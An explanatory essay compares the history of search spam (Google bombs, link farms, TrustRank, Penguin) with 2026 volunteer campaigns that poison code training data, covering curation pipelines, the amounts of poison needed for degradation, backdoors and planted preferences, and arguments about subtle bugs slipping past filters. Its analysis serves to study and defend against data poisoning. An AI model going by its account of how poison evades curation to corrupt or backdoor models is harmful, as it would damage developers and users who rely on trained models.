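# What the History of Search Spam Predicts About Crowds Poisoning Code Training Data

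## How search engines and code models take in what strangers publish

Data poisoning means publishing or altering material so that an AI model trained on it behaves worse or differently. Since January 2026, volunteers have been trying this on models that write software, by putting faulty code online where the models' developers are likely to collect it. Search engines have faced a similar problem since the late 1990s. They also collect pages that anyone can write, and they must assess them automatically because there are too many for people to read. Publishers soon work out roughly what raises a page's ranking, and some cheat, alone or in crowds. A crowd here means many people working towards a shared aim without a common employer, whether paid, rewarded or unpaid.

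### Search spam

*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010), a survey of roughly the first decade of the contest between spammers and search engines, divides the web into a closed part and an open part. The closed part is a small number of carefully kept collections that a search engine can trust outright, and the open part is nearly everything else. The survey defines search engine spamming as a malicious attempt to influence the outcome of a ranking algorithm, usually to rank a page higher than it deserves. Search spam is the content or links that somebody creates for that purpose. For hard cases, the survey cites a test that Perkins proposed in 2001, which is essentially whether the publisher would have done the same thing if search engines did not exist.

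Search engines rank pages by how well they match the query and how authoritative they seem overall, and spammers manipulated the signals used to judge both. At first they stuffed pages with keywords. When engines began scoring pages by the links pointing to them, as Google's early PageRank formula did, spammers built networks of pages that linked to each other. When blogs, forums and wikis let visitors write on other people's pages, spammers put their links there. Spammers never knew the exact ranking formula, and Castillo and Davison argue that the best strategy for spammers was to manipulate every signal they believed the formula used.

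The survey borrows the distinction between boosting and hiding from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's 2005 taxonomy. Boosting techniques promote a page directly by manipulating its text or links. Hiding techniques conceal the manipulation, for example by showing one version of a page to the engine's crawler (the program that fetches pages automatically) and another to human visitors. Poisoned code also needs both, but in the same file. A spammer can put the manipulation and the sales pitch on separate pages, whereas someone who publishes a faulty file has to leave the fault in it for the model to learn and still make the file look ordinary.

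Castillo and Davison also separate spammers by motive. Activists spam to promote a political message or cause, and the survey's example is the coordinated linking that made George W. Bush's home page the first result for "miserable failure" around the 2004 election. Most spammers wanted money. In 2005 a typical spammer could expect a few dollars for a sale through Amazon or eBay, about $6 for a sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 for a new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to stay in profit. A search engine could therefore defeat many of these spammers by making spam somewhat less effective, without making it impossible. Volunteers who poison code don't depend on profit. They give up when they lose interest or hope, which is harder to forecast.

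Spam was widespread by the mid-2000s. Castillo and Davison report that Ntoulas and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of pages from a large search engine and classed 70% of the .biz pages as spam, 35% of the .us pages and 20% of the .com pages. The top results were probably worse, because spammers concentrate there. Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages with PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had got there through link manipulation. They used nearly the bare formula, so their figure describes an undefended system, whereas commercial engines of the time already had countermeasures.

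The survey's warning that spam and low quality are different things, though they often occur together, applies almost unchanged to code. A quality check is therefore a poor way to detect manipulation. In 2006, for example, Google temporarily removed bmw.de from its index for manipulation, although the site was not junk.

### From public repository to trained model

A code corpus is the collection of source files and text about code that developers use to train a model. They build it with a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps that selects, cleans and filters the raw material. The leading commercial laboratories mostly keep their pipelines private, so open projects give the clearest view of how curation works.

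The first step is to collect the code. The largest open example is *The Stack v3*, released in 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face listed every repository it could find in two public archives of GitHub, the site where most programmers share their projects, and downloaded a snapshot of each. This produced 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion file entries, but 28.3 billion entries were kept without their content because the files were binaries, too large, or in no language the software recognised. Programmers do not have to apply to have their code included. The only reputation check at this stage applies to forks, which are copies of someone else's project. Hugging Face downloaded a fork only if at least five users had given it a star, GitHub's version of a "like". Text about code is collected separately, through general web crawls. In *Anti-AI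 in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that three widely used text corpora all start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The next step is selection by licence and file type. Hugging Face's software looks for licence files, applies each one to the folders it covers, and drops code whose licence restricts reuse. Files with no detected licence stay in. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a newsletter article on the release, calls this automated labelling error-prone and repeats the makers' warning that the corpus may contain malicious code. The licence check concerns copyright and doesn't test whether the code works.

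Near-duplicate removal follows, since programmers copy each other constantly. The usual method cuts each file into short overlapping runs of tokens (the word-like pieces that a model reads) and estimates how many runs two files share:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two files' sets of runs, and $J$ goes from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. Files above a chosen similarity form a cluster. Hugging Face keeps one file per cluster, chosen first by stars. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a corpus that draws on about 192 million public repositories, keeps roughly half of each cluster, also ranked by stars first, and still lost 44% of its files at this step. So deduplication, which developers built for quite different reasons, also defends against the easiest trick available to a crowd, publishing one bad file over and over.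 Stars are a reputation signal, a measure of standing used as a proxy for quality, much as search engines used inbound links.

Rule-based filters then remove files that don't look like ordinary code, such as those that are mostly numbers, have very long lines, or were generated by a program. Many of these rules go back to *StarCoder*, an early open code model (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023). Eighteen volunteers reviewed samples from 300 file types, and the team dropped 36 types as a result. The volunteers were asked whether each file looked like normal code written by a human, but not whether it ran correctly, because the aim at the time was to remove clutter.

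After these steps, The Stack v3 shrinks from 113.7 terabytes to 15.9, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, but the number of repositories falls only from 224 million to 173 million. The training set therefore still includes something from about three quarters of the repositories the crawler visited.

Many developers add learned quality scores. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized model, describes a scoring model that sorts code into medium and high grades after rule-based cleaning. Tu and colleagues have a large language model label 50,000 sample files in each programming language, then train small classifiers to imitate those labels across the whole corpus. One classifier predicts what a file is for, another predicts whether it contains real problem-solving logic, and a third scores its presentation out of ten. These methods make much finer distinctions than a limit on line length,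 but they still grade a file by how closely it resembles good code, so a function with one wrong sign can score well.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the entire corpus. Developers often run it in phases and save the best data for the end. They also reuse one another's datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose repository code came from two public Nvidia collections. In the main phase, its developers trained it on the original code three times and added machine-written reviews, explanations, rewrites, and translations of that code into other programming languages. A bad file in a popular collection could therefore reach several models, each more than once. Machine rewriting might copy the file's error into new text or repair it.

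Post-training comes last and turns the raw model into a usable assistant. Developers fine-tune it on worked examples and then typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for good results, such as code that passes its tests. This stage is partly sheltered from the open web, but strangers' code can still get in through exercises made from public files. Tu and colleagues, for example, turn selected public files into about 150 billion tokens of programming exercises, with solutions and candidate tests, and intend them for both fine-tuning and a late phase of pretraining.

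### Three aims and three very different amounts

People who speak of "poisoning AI" may have any of three things in mind, and these call for amounts of poison that differ enormously.

General degradation is the attempt to make a model worse at everything, or at a whole field such as coding. Poison Fountain, a 2026 campaign to feed faulty code and text to AI crawlers, has this aim. Futurism described it as a possible thorn in the industry's side if its supporters could reach a large enough scale. Reaching that scale would be hard. The bad examples have to compete with all the good examples of the same thing, so their effect presumably depends on their share of the corpus. As an illustration, if poisoning one token in a hundred were enough, that would mean 49 billion tokens for a corpus the size of The Stack v3, counted after filtering.

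A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned documents and shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model a different response to it, and a few poisoned ones may be enough. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested this with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on four sizes of model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model, and the number needed did not grow with the size of the model or its dataset. That result has greatly encouraged campaigners, but it is a poor guide to whether poisoning can make a model worse in general, because the models behaved normally whenever the trigger was absent.

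A planted preference is a claim or recommendation that poisoned documents teach a model to favour. For code, it might be a particular library or an unsafe way of storing passwords. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) gives the example of someone who publishes many free web pages saying that lettuce cures cancer, in the hope that a model will repeat the claim to patients. The article also reports that researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a well-known training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models became more likely to spread harmful claims. The same share of The Stack v3 would be 49 million tokens, about as much text as a few hundred novels. A determined crowd could write that much or generate it with a machine. The amount of text needed to plant a preference probably depends on how much honest material covers the same narrow point, and the medical result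 may not apply to code.

### What would count as lasting damage

A campaign causes lasting corruption only if its poison enters a training corpus, survives curation, and keeps affecting released models after developers have had time to respond.

Entry and survival together determine the inclusion rate, the share of published poisoned documents that end up in the finished corpus. If crawlers pick up a fifth of what a crowd publishes and filters let half of that through, the inclusion rate is 10%, so 10,000 of every 100,000 published files reach the corpus. Campaigners can count the files they publish but can rarely count how many are collected or kept because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, commercial crawlers do not disclose what they fetch or store. Search spammers, by contrast, could type in a query and see whether their spam had worked.

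Search and code differ most in how long bad content persists. A search engine that spots a spam page can drop it from the index, and the page stops appearing in results. A trained model keeps what it learned until its developer corrects it or trains a new one. However, developers choose when to collect data and when to train. Hugging Face finished its crawl on 7 August 2025, and Tu and colleagues stopped downloading repositories that October, so neither corpus can contain anything that volunteers published in 2026. Both corpora also keep provenance, the record of where a document came from, who published it and when. Once somebody identifies a bad source, its files are easy to find and remove from the next version.

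Campaigners and sceptics mostly argue about whether the output of anti-AI tools survives the filters on training data. Zhang and colleagues tallied opinions in 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about that output. In 11 threads people asserted that it gets past the filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. In four threads people doubted that it reaches a corpus in the first place, and in one they were confident that it does.

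*Poison Fountain*, a thread that atomic128 opened on the programmers' forum Hacker News in January 2026, contains a clearer account of the reasoning behind the opinions. Sceptics there said that big laboratories have whole data-quality divisions that test how a batch of data affects a model before committing to it, and that developers go back to the previous version if a batch turns out bad. Several thought that publishing the poison openly gives the laboratories free examples for improving their filters, and one pointed to Google's long experience of filtering out machine-made web spam. In heise online's *Like peeing in the sea*, Xe Iaso, who is also sceptical, makes the comparison in the title about poisoning training data. According to the article, Iaso founded a company that sells a different kind of protection against AI crawlers.

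Supporters answered that the material differs every time, so nobody can filter it by matching known text, and that the mistakes are hard to see. One posted a sample of orbital code with a wrong radius for the Earth and a minus sign where a plus belonged, and challenged the others to find the errors without looking anything up. Another wrote that "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve." A filter strict enough to catch every subtle bug would also throw out a lot of honest code, because honest code is full of bugs too.

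The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of poison. The sceptics are very likely right that statistical checks work on statistically unusual text, which most machine-made web spam was, but the orbital code is not unusual in that way. Zhang and colleagues identify the underlying assumption that a document's surface quality reflects the quality of its content, and say that nobody had tested it on fluent material that was deliberately wrong. The sceptics' second argument avoids this problem, because a laboratory can measure how a batch of data affects a model without spotting the bad line. But such a test detects general degradation far more readily than a backdoor, which is designed to leave ordinary performance unchanged.

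## Google bombs and the unpaid crowds behind them

The "miserable failure" campaign against George W. Bush, which began as a political joke, is the search case most like Poison Fountain. In October 2003 a computer programmer in Washington state asked other bloggers to help him make Bush's White House biography the first Google result for the phrase. The unpaid bloggers succeeded in about six weeks, and the page stayed on top for just over three years, apart from a short gap. People called such a campaign a Google bomb, or a link bomb because it worked on other search engines too.

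### How a page ranked for words it didn't contain

Anchor text is the clickable words of a link. Google treated them as a description of the linked page, so a page could rank for a phrase that appeared only in other people's links. This usually helped, because organisations' own pages often lack the plain words that searchers type. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search engines, asked Google about this in December 2000. Its director of technology, Craig Silverstein, gave the example of "bush for president merchandise", a search that brought up the official Bush campaign store first.

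A Google search for a crude insult once returned an online store selling George W. Bush merchandise as its top result. Sullivan (2001), in *Bush's Dubious Victory At Google*, traced the result to a satirical magazine, HugeDisk, which had linked to the store with the insult as anchor text. That single link seems to have been enough, though Google would confirm only that it had contributed. Plenty of other pages matched the insult, but the store scored far higher with Google because of ordinary links from people with no interest in the joke, so HugeDisk only had to connect it to the words. The store held the top spot for about three months and lost it when Google updated its index, after HugeDisk had removed the link.

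A few months later Adam Mathes, a Stanford student, did the same thing on purpose. He got a friend's site to the top of Google's results for "talentless hack" and named the practice Google bombing.

### "Miserable failure"

The phrase "miserable failure" came from Richard Gephardt, a Democrat running for president, who used it to describe Bush's time in office. George Johnston, a programmer, used the phrase to link to Bush's biography on his blog and asked readers to copy the link. According to a New York Times report that survives in a forum thread, *Miserable failure* (Mottle, 2003), he also wrote to other bloggers who disliked Bush, and many of them passed the request to their own readers. Snopes' *Miserable Failure* (2003) reports that the biography ranked second in Google's results for the phrase by the last week of November and first soon afterwards.

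Johnston told the New York Times that he was surprised how easy it had been. In *Engineering Google Results to Make a Political Point* (McNichol, 2004), he credited a handful of blogs with much of the work and said the idea spread because like-minded people found it funny. He didn't know how many links it had taken.

Nobody else knew exactly either. Sullivan estimated a few hundred at most in ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure*. Tatum tried to count them in 2005 for *Deconstructing Google bombs*. He found 2,690 links to the biography, or about 1,000 after dropping repeated domains. Of these, about 43% were from government sites and unrelated to the prank. Another 43% were from blogs and personal pages, most of which had joined in, which would make roughly 400 participating sites. Sullivan objected in Search Engine Watch's *Looking At Google Bombs, But Not Very Well* (2005)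 that Google displayed only some of the links it knew about, and that MSN's search engine listed nearly 30,000 to the same page. The true number of participants in 2005 may therefore have been several times Tatum's. But the prank had already had almost two years of publicity by then, so a few hundred links is still the best estimate of what it took to succeed.

Bush's supporters responded with Google bombs of their own. Mail & Guardian's *Bush bombs 'miserable failure' in cyberspace battle* (2004) reported that by late January 2004 the contest had lifted Jimmy Carter's White House profile and Michael Moore's home page to second and third place. Google had said at first that the prank hurt no users because it displaced no clearly legitimate site. Sullivan disagreed, because Gephardt's campaign site had the best claim to the phrase and had slipped from third place to seventh in three weeks,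 while an Atlantic Monthly article about his use of the phrase had dropped from second to sixth.

The effect also spread to searches that Johnston had not targeted. By June 2005, the biography ranked first on Google for "failure" and "miserable" as separate searches, according to Search Engine Watch's *Variation on a Theme*. A security problem later exposed the White House site's search statistics, and Search Engine Watch's *Failure Most Popular Term Sending Traffic From Google To US White House* reported that "failure" sent the site more visitors from Google than any other term.

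### Why crowds won on phrases that nobody else wanted

Google said that bombs depended on a lack of relevant results. If the best honest page for a phrase has ten links that use the phrase as anchor text, 300 bloggers linking to another page can easily push it higher in the results. If the best page has 100,000 such links, the bloggers' 300 links equal 0.3% of that number and probably change nothing. This arithmetic is simplified, because links from popular sites counted for more. McNichol reported that some bombs may have needed as few as 20 links. In summer 2005, Tatum asked his undergraduates to get a cause they cared about to the top of Google, and they did so for the phrase "issues that matter".

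Silverstein doubted that anyone could do the same to a query with well-defined results, such as "I.B.M." There is less evidence for this half of the claim, partly because people publicise the bombs that work. But some campaigns targeted contested searches. One tried to displace a site run by the white supremacist group Stormfront as the top result for "Martin Luther King". Bloggers with large audiences joined in, according to *Dropping Google Bombs Against Hate*, an internetnews.com article. Carlson (2007) checked just before the King holiday and found the site still on the first page of results, as reported in *Google PageRanks MLK Mistake*.

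A larger attempt came before the 2006 midterm elections. ABC News' *Google Bombing Politicians* reports that Chris Bowers of the liberal blog MyDD collected unflattering news stories about some 50 Republican candidates and asked bloggers to link each candidate's name to one of the stories. *Gaming the Search Engine, in a Political Season* (Zeller, 2006) judged that the attempt had worked "somewhat". Benton's *A New Campaign Tactic* reports that the New York Times had expected the outcome to depend heavily on how much political discussion was already tied to each name. Search results for a little-known candidate's name are much easier to manipulate than those for Martin Luther King's.

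Search terms were hard to capture when strong links already used them, which may explain one apparent counterexample. In March 2004 a New York estate agent noticed that a search for "Jew" returned an anti-Semitic site first. Bloggers responded by linking the word to Wikipedia's article on the subject, and in about a month that article ranked first, although Google listed more than four million results for the word. Tatum's data suggest that the competition was weak despite the many pages containing the word, because the anti-Semitic site had apparently reached first place with only the links among its own pages. The same is probably true of "failure", a common word that hardly anybody uses to link to a page they want others to visit.

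A crowd would find it easier to corrupt what models learn about an obscure library with a dozen public examples than to make them worse at programming in general, just as "talentless hack" was an easier target for a Google bomb than "I.B.M." would have been.

### Why Google left it alone for three years

In December 2003 Silverstein said that Google's results simply reflected opinion on the web. The following month he told McNichol that bombs affected one of the more than 200 million queries Google handled each day, and that the fad would pass because nobody would want to spend a lifetime on it. People did lose interest, but their links stayed up. In *Google bombing from a time perspective*, Bar-Ilan (2007) looked at nine once-successful bombs that were between 10 and 40 months old in August 2005. Six of the target pages still held top positions. How well a bomb lasted seemed to depend on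 its motive (humour, ego or ideology) and on the community behind it.

Even moving the targeted page didn't help for long. In September 2006 the White House moved Bush's biography to a new address, and the old page dropped out of the results. Search Engine Watch's *Bush Bio Changes For Miserable Failure Query Due To White House Change* (2006) found the biography back on top, at the new address, a day after people noticed the change.

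By then Google had stopped calling the result the web's opinion. Mayer (2005), a Google director, called it a prank in *Googlebombing 'failure'* and acknowledged complaints from users who took it for political bias. She said the company was reluctant to alter results by hand and that pranks did not affect the overall quality of search. In Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A "Prank" And Not Web's Opinion, Says Google*, Sullivan argued that Google might well have intervened if somebody had bought the same few hundred links. He also noted that AOL, which showed Google's results, had removed the biography by hand. Google could have done the same, but it didn't want to make such decisions one query at a time and didn't think the problem was worth an engineer's attention.

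Google eventually acted against Googlebombs out of concern for its reputation. *A quick word about Googlebombs* (Moulton and Carattini, 2007) explains that the pranks had been a low priority because they involved such obscure phrases, but that more and more people assumed the results were Google's opinion or that Google had written them in by hand. Their team wanted to correct that impression. According to Cutts, in *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, Moulton and Carattini did the work in "20% time", the part of the week that Google let engineers spend on side projects.

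### The 2007 fix and what got past it

Google announced the change on 25 January 2007. Moulton and Carattini said that better analysis of the web's link structure now automatically reduced the impact of many bombs, and that searchers would typically see discussion of the prank instead of its target. They said there were fewer than a hundred well-known bombs and did not claim to have caught them all. The first result for "miserable failure" became a BBC article about the campaign.

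The method worked in several languages. Raw Story's *Bush no longer 'miserable failure;' Google defuses 'link bombs'* (2007) lists bombs against Vladimir Putin in Russian and Brazil's President Lula in Portuguese among those that no longer worked. It also lists "French military victories", which had led to a spoof page suggesting "French military defeats". Belam had found that bomb still working two days earlier in *Google kills the political Googlebomb* (2007), so either the change took several days to reach every query or Google responded to his report.

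Google's fix for "miserable failure" held, but similar bombs kept appearing. In April 2007 Bush's page returned to the top for "failure" after the White House used that word on it. Sullivan concluded in Search Engine Land's *Bush* that the fix stopped applying once a page contained the words used in links to it. That spring fans of the comedian Stephen Colbert made him the first result for "greatest living American", and Google removed him in May. In February 2008 Bush was on top again for "who is a failure", apparently because Google's system had not recognised the longer phrase as part of the old bomb.

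Barack Obama inherited the links after his inauguration in January 2009, when the White House redirected Bush's old biography to Obama's, signalling search engines to transfer the old page's credit. Search Engine Land's *Obama Is "Failure" At Google & "Miserable Failure" At Yahoo* reported that Obama's page was first on Google for "failure" on the morning of 23 January and was gone by that afternoon.

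The speed made people suspect that somebody at Google had stepped in. In *Detecting Googlebombs*, Cutts said nobody had changed anything by hand and explained that the system had two parts. One reduced the effect of known bombs and ran all the time. The other looked for new bombs, and because it had to process Google's entire index, the company had run it only five or six times in 2008. The December run had missed "failure". Google ran it again because of the fuss in January, and this time it caught both "failure" and "cheerful achievement", a friendly bomb started by an admirer of Obama. Later that year, Search Engine Land's *Obama* found that a reworded query, "who is failure", returned Obama first.

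The links kept working for years on rival search engines that dealt with them less thoroughly than Google did. In 2009, Sullivan found that Bush's biography ranked third for "miserable failure" on Bing and fifth on Yahoo. According to *How a Search Engine Might Fight Googlebombing*, it was in the top four on both around January 2011, more than seven years after a six-week linking campaign.

A different kind of page survived because it was relevant to the search. The writer Dan Savage had created a site that gave an obscene meaning to the surname of Rick Santorum, a Republican politician, and it still ranked near the top of searches for the name in 2012. Fortune's *Santorum's Google problem isn't Google's problem* (2012) argued that this was not a Google bomb, since the page really was about Santorum and people linked to it for that reason. Google never had to judge whether the page was fair.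 Its fix seems to have relied on a mismatch between the text of the links to a page and the page's content, and this page had no such mismatch. A filter for training data would have much the same difficulty with a faulty sorting function in a file labeled as a sorting function.

The fix took only part of two engineers' time and a handful of runs through the index each year. Google kept using anchor text for everything else, so searches like the one for campaign merchandise still benefited from it. Moulton and Carattini described the fix's effect on results as very limited but didn't count the honest pages it had pushed down. There were probably not many, since the fix had fewer than a hundred well-known targets. Some readers of Cutts's explanation complained that Bush had been linked to "failure" for years and Obama for only days, and they took that as proof of the bias the fix was supposed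 to disprove.

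## Link farms, paid links and the trust scores built against them

Unlike the bloggers behind "miserable failure", commercial spammers had to compete for their searches, such as those for loans, casinos and sunglasses. Many sites already matched the words, and search engines ranked the most authoritative ones first. Crowds of volunteers weren't going to link to a loan broker, so spammers made the links themselves, on networks of pages called link farms, or paid other sites for them. Spaniol (2010), in *Web Spam*, cites an estimate that spammers could have earned $4.5 billion in 2004 if they had completely fooled every search engine on every query worth money.

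### How a farm creates authority

PageRank, Google's early link-based score, gives more weight to links from pages that score well themselves. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page $p$ as

$$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\frac{1}{N}$$

The sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, $\omega(q)$ is the number of links on $q$, and $N$ is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor $\alpha$ is usually 0.85, so each page splits 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to and the other 15% equally among all pages on the web. The scores add up to 1, so the average is $1/N$.

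Those equal shares are what a farm exploits. Every page gets a small score just for existing, and a spammer can create pages very cheaply. The textbook chapter *Link Analysis* works through the simplest case, in which a target page links to $m$ supporting pages and each of them links only to the target. Let $y$ be the target's score, $x$ the score that reaches it through links from outside the farm, $\beta$ the damping factor and $n$ the number of pages on the web. Each supporting page then has a score of $\beta y/m + (1-\beta)/n$, made up of its part of what the target passes on and its equal share. The supporting pages send 85% of their scores back to the target, so

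$$y = x + \beta m\left(\frac{\beta y}{m} + \frac{1-\beta}{n}\right) = x + \beta^2 y + \beta(1-\beta)\frac{m}{n}$$

This leaves out the target's own equal share, which is tiny. Solving for $y$ gives

$$y = \frac{x}{1-\beta^2} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{m}{n} \approx 3.6\,x + 0.46\,\frac{m}{n}$$

when $\beta$ is 0.85. Suppose that outside links give the target 1,000 times the score of an average page, and that the spammer adds a farm of 10,000 pages. The target's score rises to about 3,600 + 4,600, or 8,200 times the average. Much of that comes from the links back to the supporting pages, which keep the score circulating inside the farm. If the target didn't link back, it would reach only about 2,300.

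The second term grows in proportion to the number of pages, so a spammer could gain authority by making more pages. But a farm still needed some outside links, because a search engine would probably never crawl it without them. Spammers bought these links or planted them on blogs and forums, and the farm multiplied their value by 3.6.

Farm owners could also cooperate. Spaniol's slides show that two owners can both gain if their target pages link to each other. Larger alliances were less stable. In a simulated ring of ten farms of different sizes, the largest farm's target scored lower than it would have alone, so its owner would have had a reason to leave. The bloggers who linked to Bush's biography had no such conflict, since they all wanted the same page to rank higher.

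Search engines responded by looking for the link pattern typical of a farm, in which one page exchanges links with a huge number of others, and removing the pages involved. Spammers then built farms with different patterns and much the same effect. According to *Link Analysis*, the possible variations are essentially endless. The alternative was to change the score itself so that a farm would gain little whatever its pattern.

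### TrustRank, step by step

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues published in 2004, relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. So if somebody identifies a few good sites by hand, the sites they link to are probably good too, and the sites those link to are somewhat less likely to be good. Linking to a good page is not evidence that a page is good, because spam often does the same. The researchers tested the idea on the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, after grouping its several billion pages into 31 million sites.

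The researchers first had to choose which sites to check. Trust spreads along links, so the most useful starting points, or seeds, are sites that lead to many others. They ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites that link out widely, and took the top 25,000. Many of these were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites compiled by people, with all its links. The researchers kept only the sites that appeared in a major web directory, about 7,900 in all.

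*Link Analysis* suggests another way to find candidates: examine the pages with the highest PageRank, on the theory that link spam cannot push a page that far up. But manipulated pages had reached the very top of the ranking by Eiron and colleagues, which Castillo and Davison cite, and that is a reason to examine the pages carefully.

Gyöngyi then reviewed the top 1,250 sites himself, after watching search company experts at work, and accepted only 178 as seeds. A site had to be free of spam, and an identifiable organisation, such as a government body, a university or a company, had to control its content. The second condition was a provenance check, included because such sites were less likely to turn to spam later. It probably explains much of why so few sites passed.

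To spread trust from the seeds, the researchers ran PageRank again with one change:

$$t = \alpha\,T\,t + (1-\alpha)\,d$$

Here $t$ is the list of trust scores, $T$ is a table of which sites link to which, and $d$ gives each of the 178 seeds a share of 1/178 and every other site nothing. The 15% that PageRank distributes across the whole web now goes only to the seeds.

Trust decays in two ways as it spreads. Each link multiplies it by the damping factor, and each site divides the trust it passes on equally among the sites it links to. The reasoning for the division is that people choose links less carefully when they add hundreds of them. If a site with a trust score of 1 links to two others, each receives 0.85 × ½, or 0.425. If one of those two sites links to ten more, each of the ten receives about 0.036.

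A farm's new pages start with no trust under this formula, so the 0.46 $m/n$ term disappears and making more of them no longer helps. The 3.6 multiplier remains, so a spammer who obtains one link from a trusted site can still circulate that trust inside a farm. TrustRank therefore made mass-produced pages nearly worthless and made links from respectable sites, which the paid-link trade sells, more valuable.

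The researchers sorted sites by PageRank into 20 bands, each with 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each. Gyöngyi could classify 748 of the 1,000, and 135 of those 748 were spam. Spam made up almost a fifth of the second-highest PageRank band and half of the ninth and tenth. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, into bands of the same sizes, the top five bands contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank band fell by seven bands on average, while most good sites stayed roughly where they were.

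TrustRank was much worse at telling good sites from bad ones lower in its ranking. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten TrustRank bands, 86% of the sampled sites it accepted would have been good, compared with 82% if it had accepted everything, and it would have lost 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites, over a third of the total, had no inbound links and got a trust score of zero whether they were good or not.

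Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this last problem minor, because sites without links rank low and few people see them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a code corpus, because a model trains on every file that gets through the filters, including millions from projects that nobody has recommended.

### Spam mass

A related measure compares the two scores directly. If a page has PageRank $r$ and TrustRank $t$, its spam mass is the share of its rank that trusted pages do not explain:

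$$\text{spam mass} = \frac{r-t}{r}$$

*Link Analysis* calculates spam mass for a web of four pages, two of which are trusted. One of the others, page A, has a PageRank of 3/9 and a TrustRank of 54/210, so its spam mass is (0.333 − 0.257) / 0.333, or about 0.23. Trusted pages account for most of its rank, so it is probably honest. The farm's target page in the earlier example had a PageRank of 8,200 times the average. If its TrustRank were only 400 times the average, its spam mass would be 0.95, and a search engine could demote it without working out how the farm's pages were linked.

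Spam mass doesn't work for obscure pages. An honest page with no inbound links has the small amount of PageRank that every page gets and no TrustRank, so its spam mass is exactly 1, the worst possible value. The measure is useful only for pages with a high PageRank, where there is a lot of authority to account for.

### Manual penalties and Penguin

Search companies already employed people to hunt for spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues described the work as very expensive and slow but critical to keeping results usable. Search companies penalized even large businesses for spam, including BMW and the electronics firm Ricoh.

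Google kept issuing manual penalties long after automated systems took over most of the work. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Spam Report* (2019) gives Google's count of messages to site owners about manual actions as 6 million in 2017 and about 4 million in 2018. Google (2020) put the number at 4.3 million for 2019, when it was finding more than 25 billion spam pages a day. The public also sent 180,000 spam reports in 2018, and Google acted on 64% of them. Staff and volunteers could have dealt with only a small fraction of all spam.

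In April 2012 Google launched an automated penalty that became known as Penguin. It lowered the rankings of sites that Google believed were breaking its rules, for example by stuffing pages with keywords or taking part in link schemes. Google (2012) kept the exact signals secret, but Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012) judged that the real impact was on sites with too many low-quality inbound links.

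Google estimated that the launch changed about 3.1% of English queries enough for a regular user to notice, and 5% of queries in Polish, which had more spam. An update that October affected 0.3% of English queries, and Cutts (2013) reported in *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* that a new version released in May 2013 affected 2.3% of US English queries. These percentages measure how much the results changed, whether the sites pushed down were honest or spam. Google didn't say how many of the demotions were mistakes.

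Site owners thought Penguin made many mistakes. Cutts's announcement drew 282 responses, including one from a site owner who claimed to run an honest site with good content and to have lost 90% of its search traffic. Others complained that obvious spam still outranked them. The commenters had reason to think well of their own sites, and nobody checked their claims, so this is poor evidence of how often Penguin was wrong. One reader also pointed out that a site can fall in the rankings without being penalized. If Google stops counting a thousand worthless links to a page, the page loses the boost they gave it, and its owner may well mistake that for a penalty.

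Recovery was slow. Later in 2012 Google introduced a disavow tool, which let site owners list inbound links for Google to ignore. Owners had to sort through their links, including any bought by a previous owner or a hired agency, and decide without knowing Google's criteria which ones were doing harm. Many also wrote to other sites asking them to remove links. Even then, they had to wait for Google to refresh its list of penalised sites. Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* reports that sites caught in the October 2014 refresh waited nearly two years for their next chance to recover.

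Penguin also gave spammers a new way to try to lower a competitor's ranking, by pointing bad links at its site. People in the trade called this negative SEO, after search engine optimisation, the business of improving a site's ranking. Several of Cutts's readers blamed Google for making it possible, though one who was worried about it admitted to never having experienced it. The fear was clearly widespread, but it is much less clear how often such attacks worked.

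### Ignoring bad links

In September 2016 Google made two changes to Penguin, both among site owners' top requests. According to *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi* (Illyes, 2016), the Vietnamese edition of the announcement, Penguin would now update continuously, as Google revisited each page, and would devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of a whole site.

Devaluing bad links removes most of the point of negative SEO, because a link that Google ignores can't lower a site's ranking. It also makes mistakes less harmful, since an honest site that Google misjudges loses the credit from some of its links but keeps whatever it has earned in other ways.

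Developers who clean a code corpus face a similar choice. If they drop a bad file, its author loses only that file. But if they blacklist every project where they find one, a stranger could get an honest project removed by adding a bad file to it.

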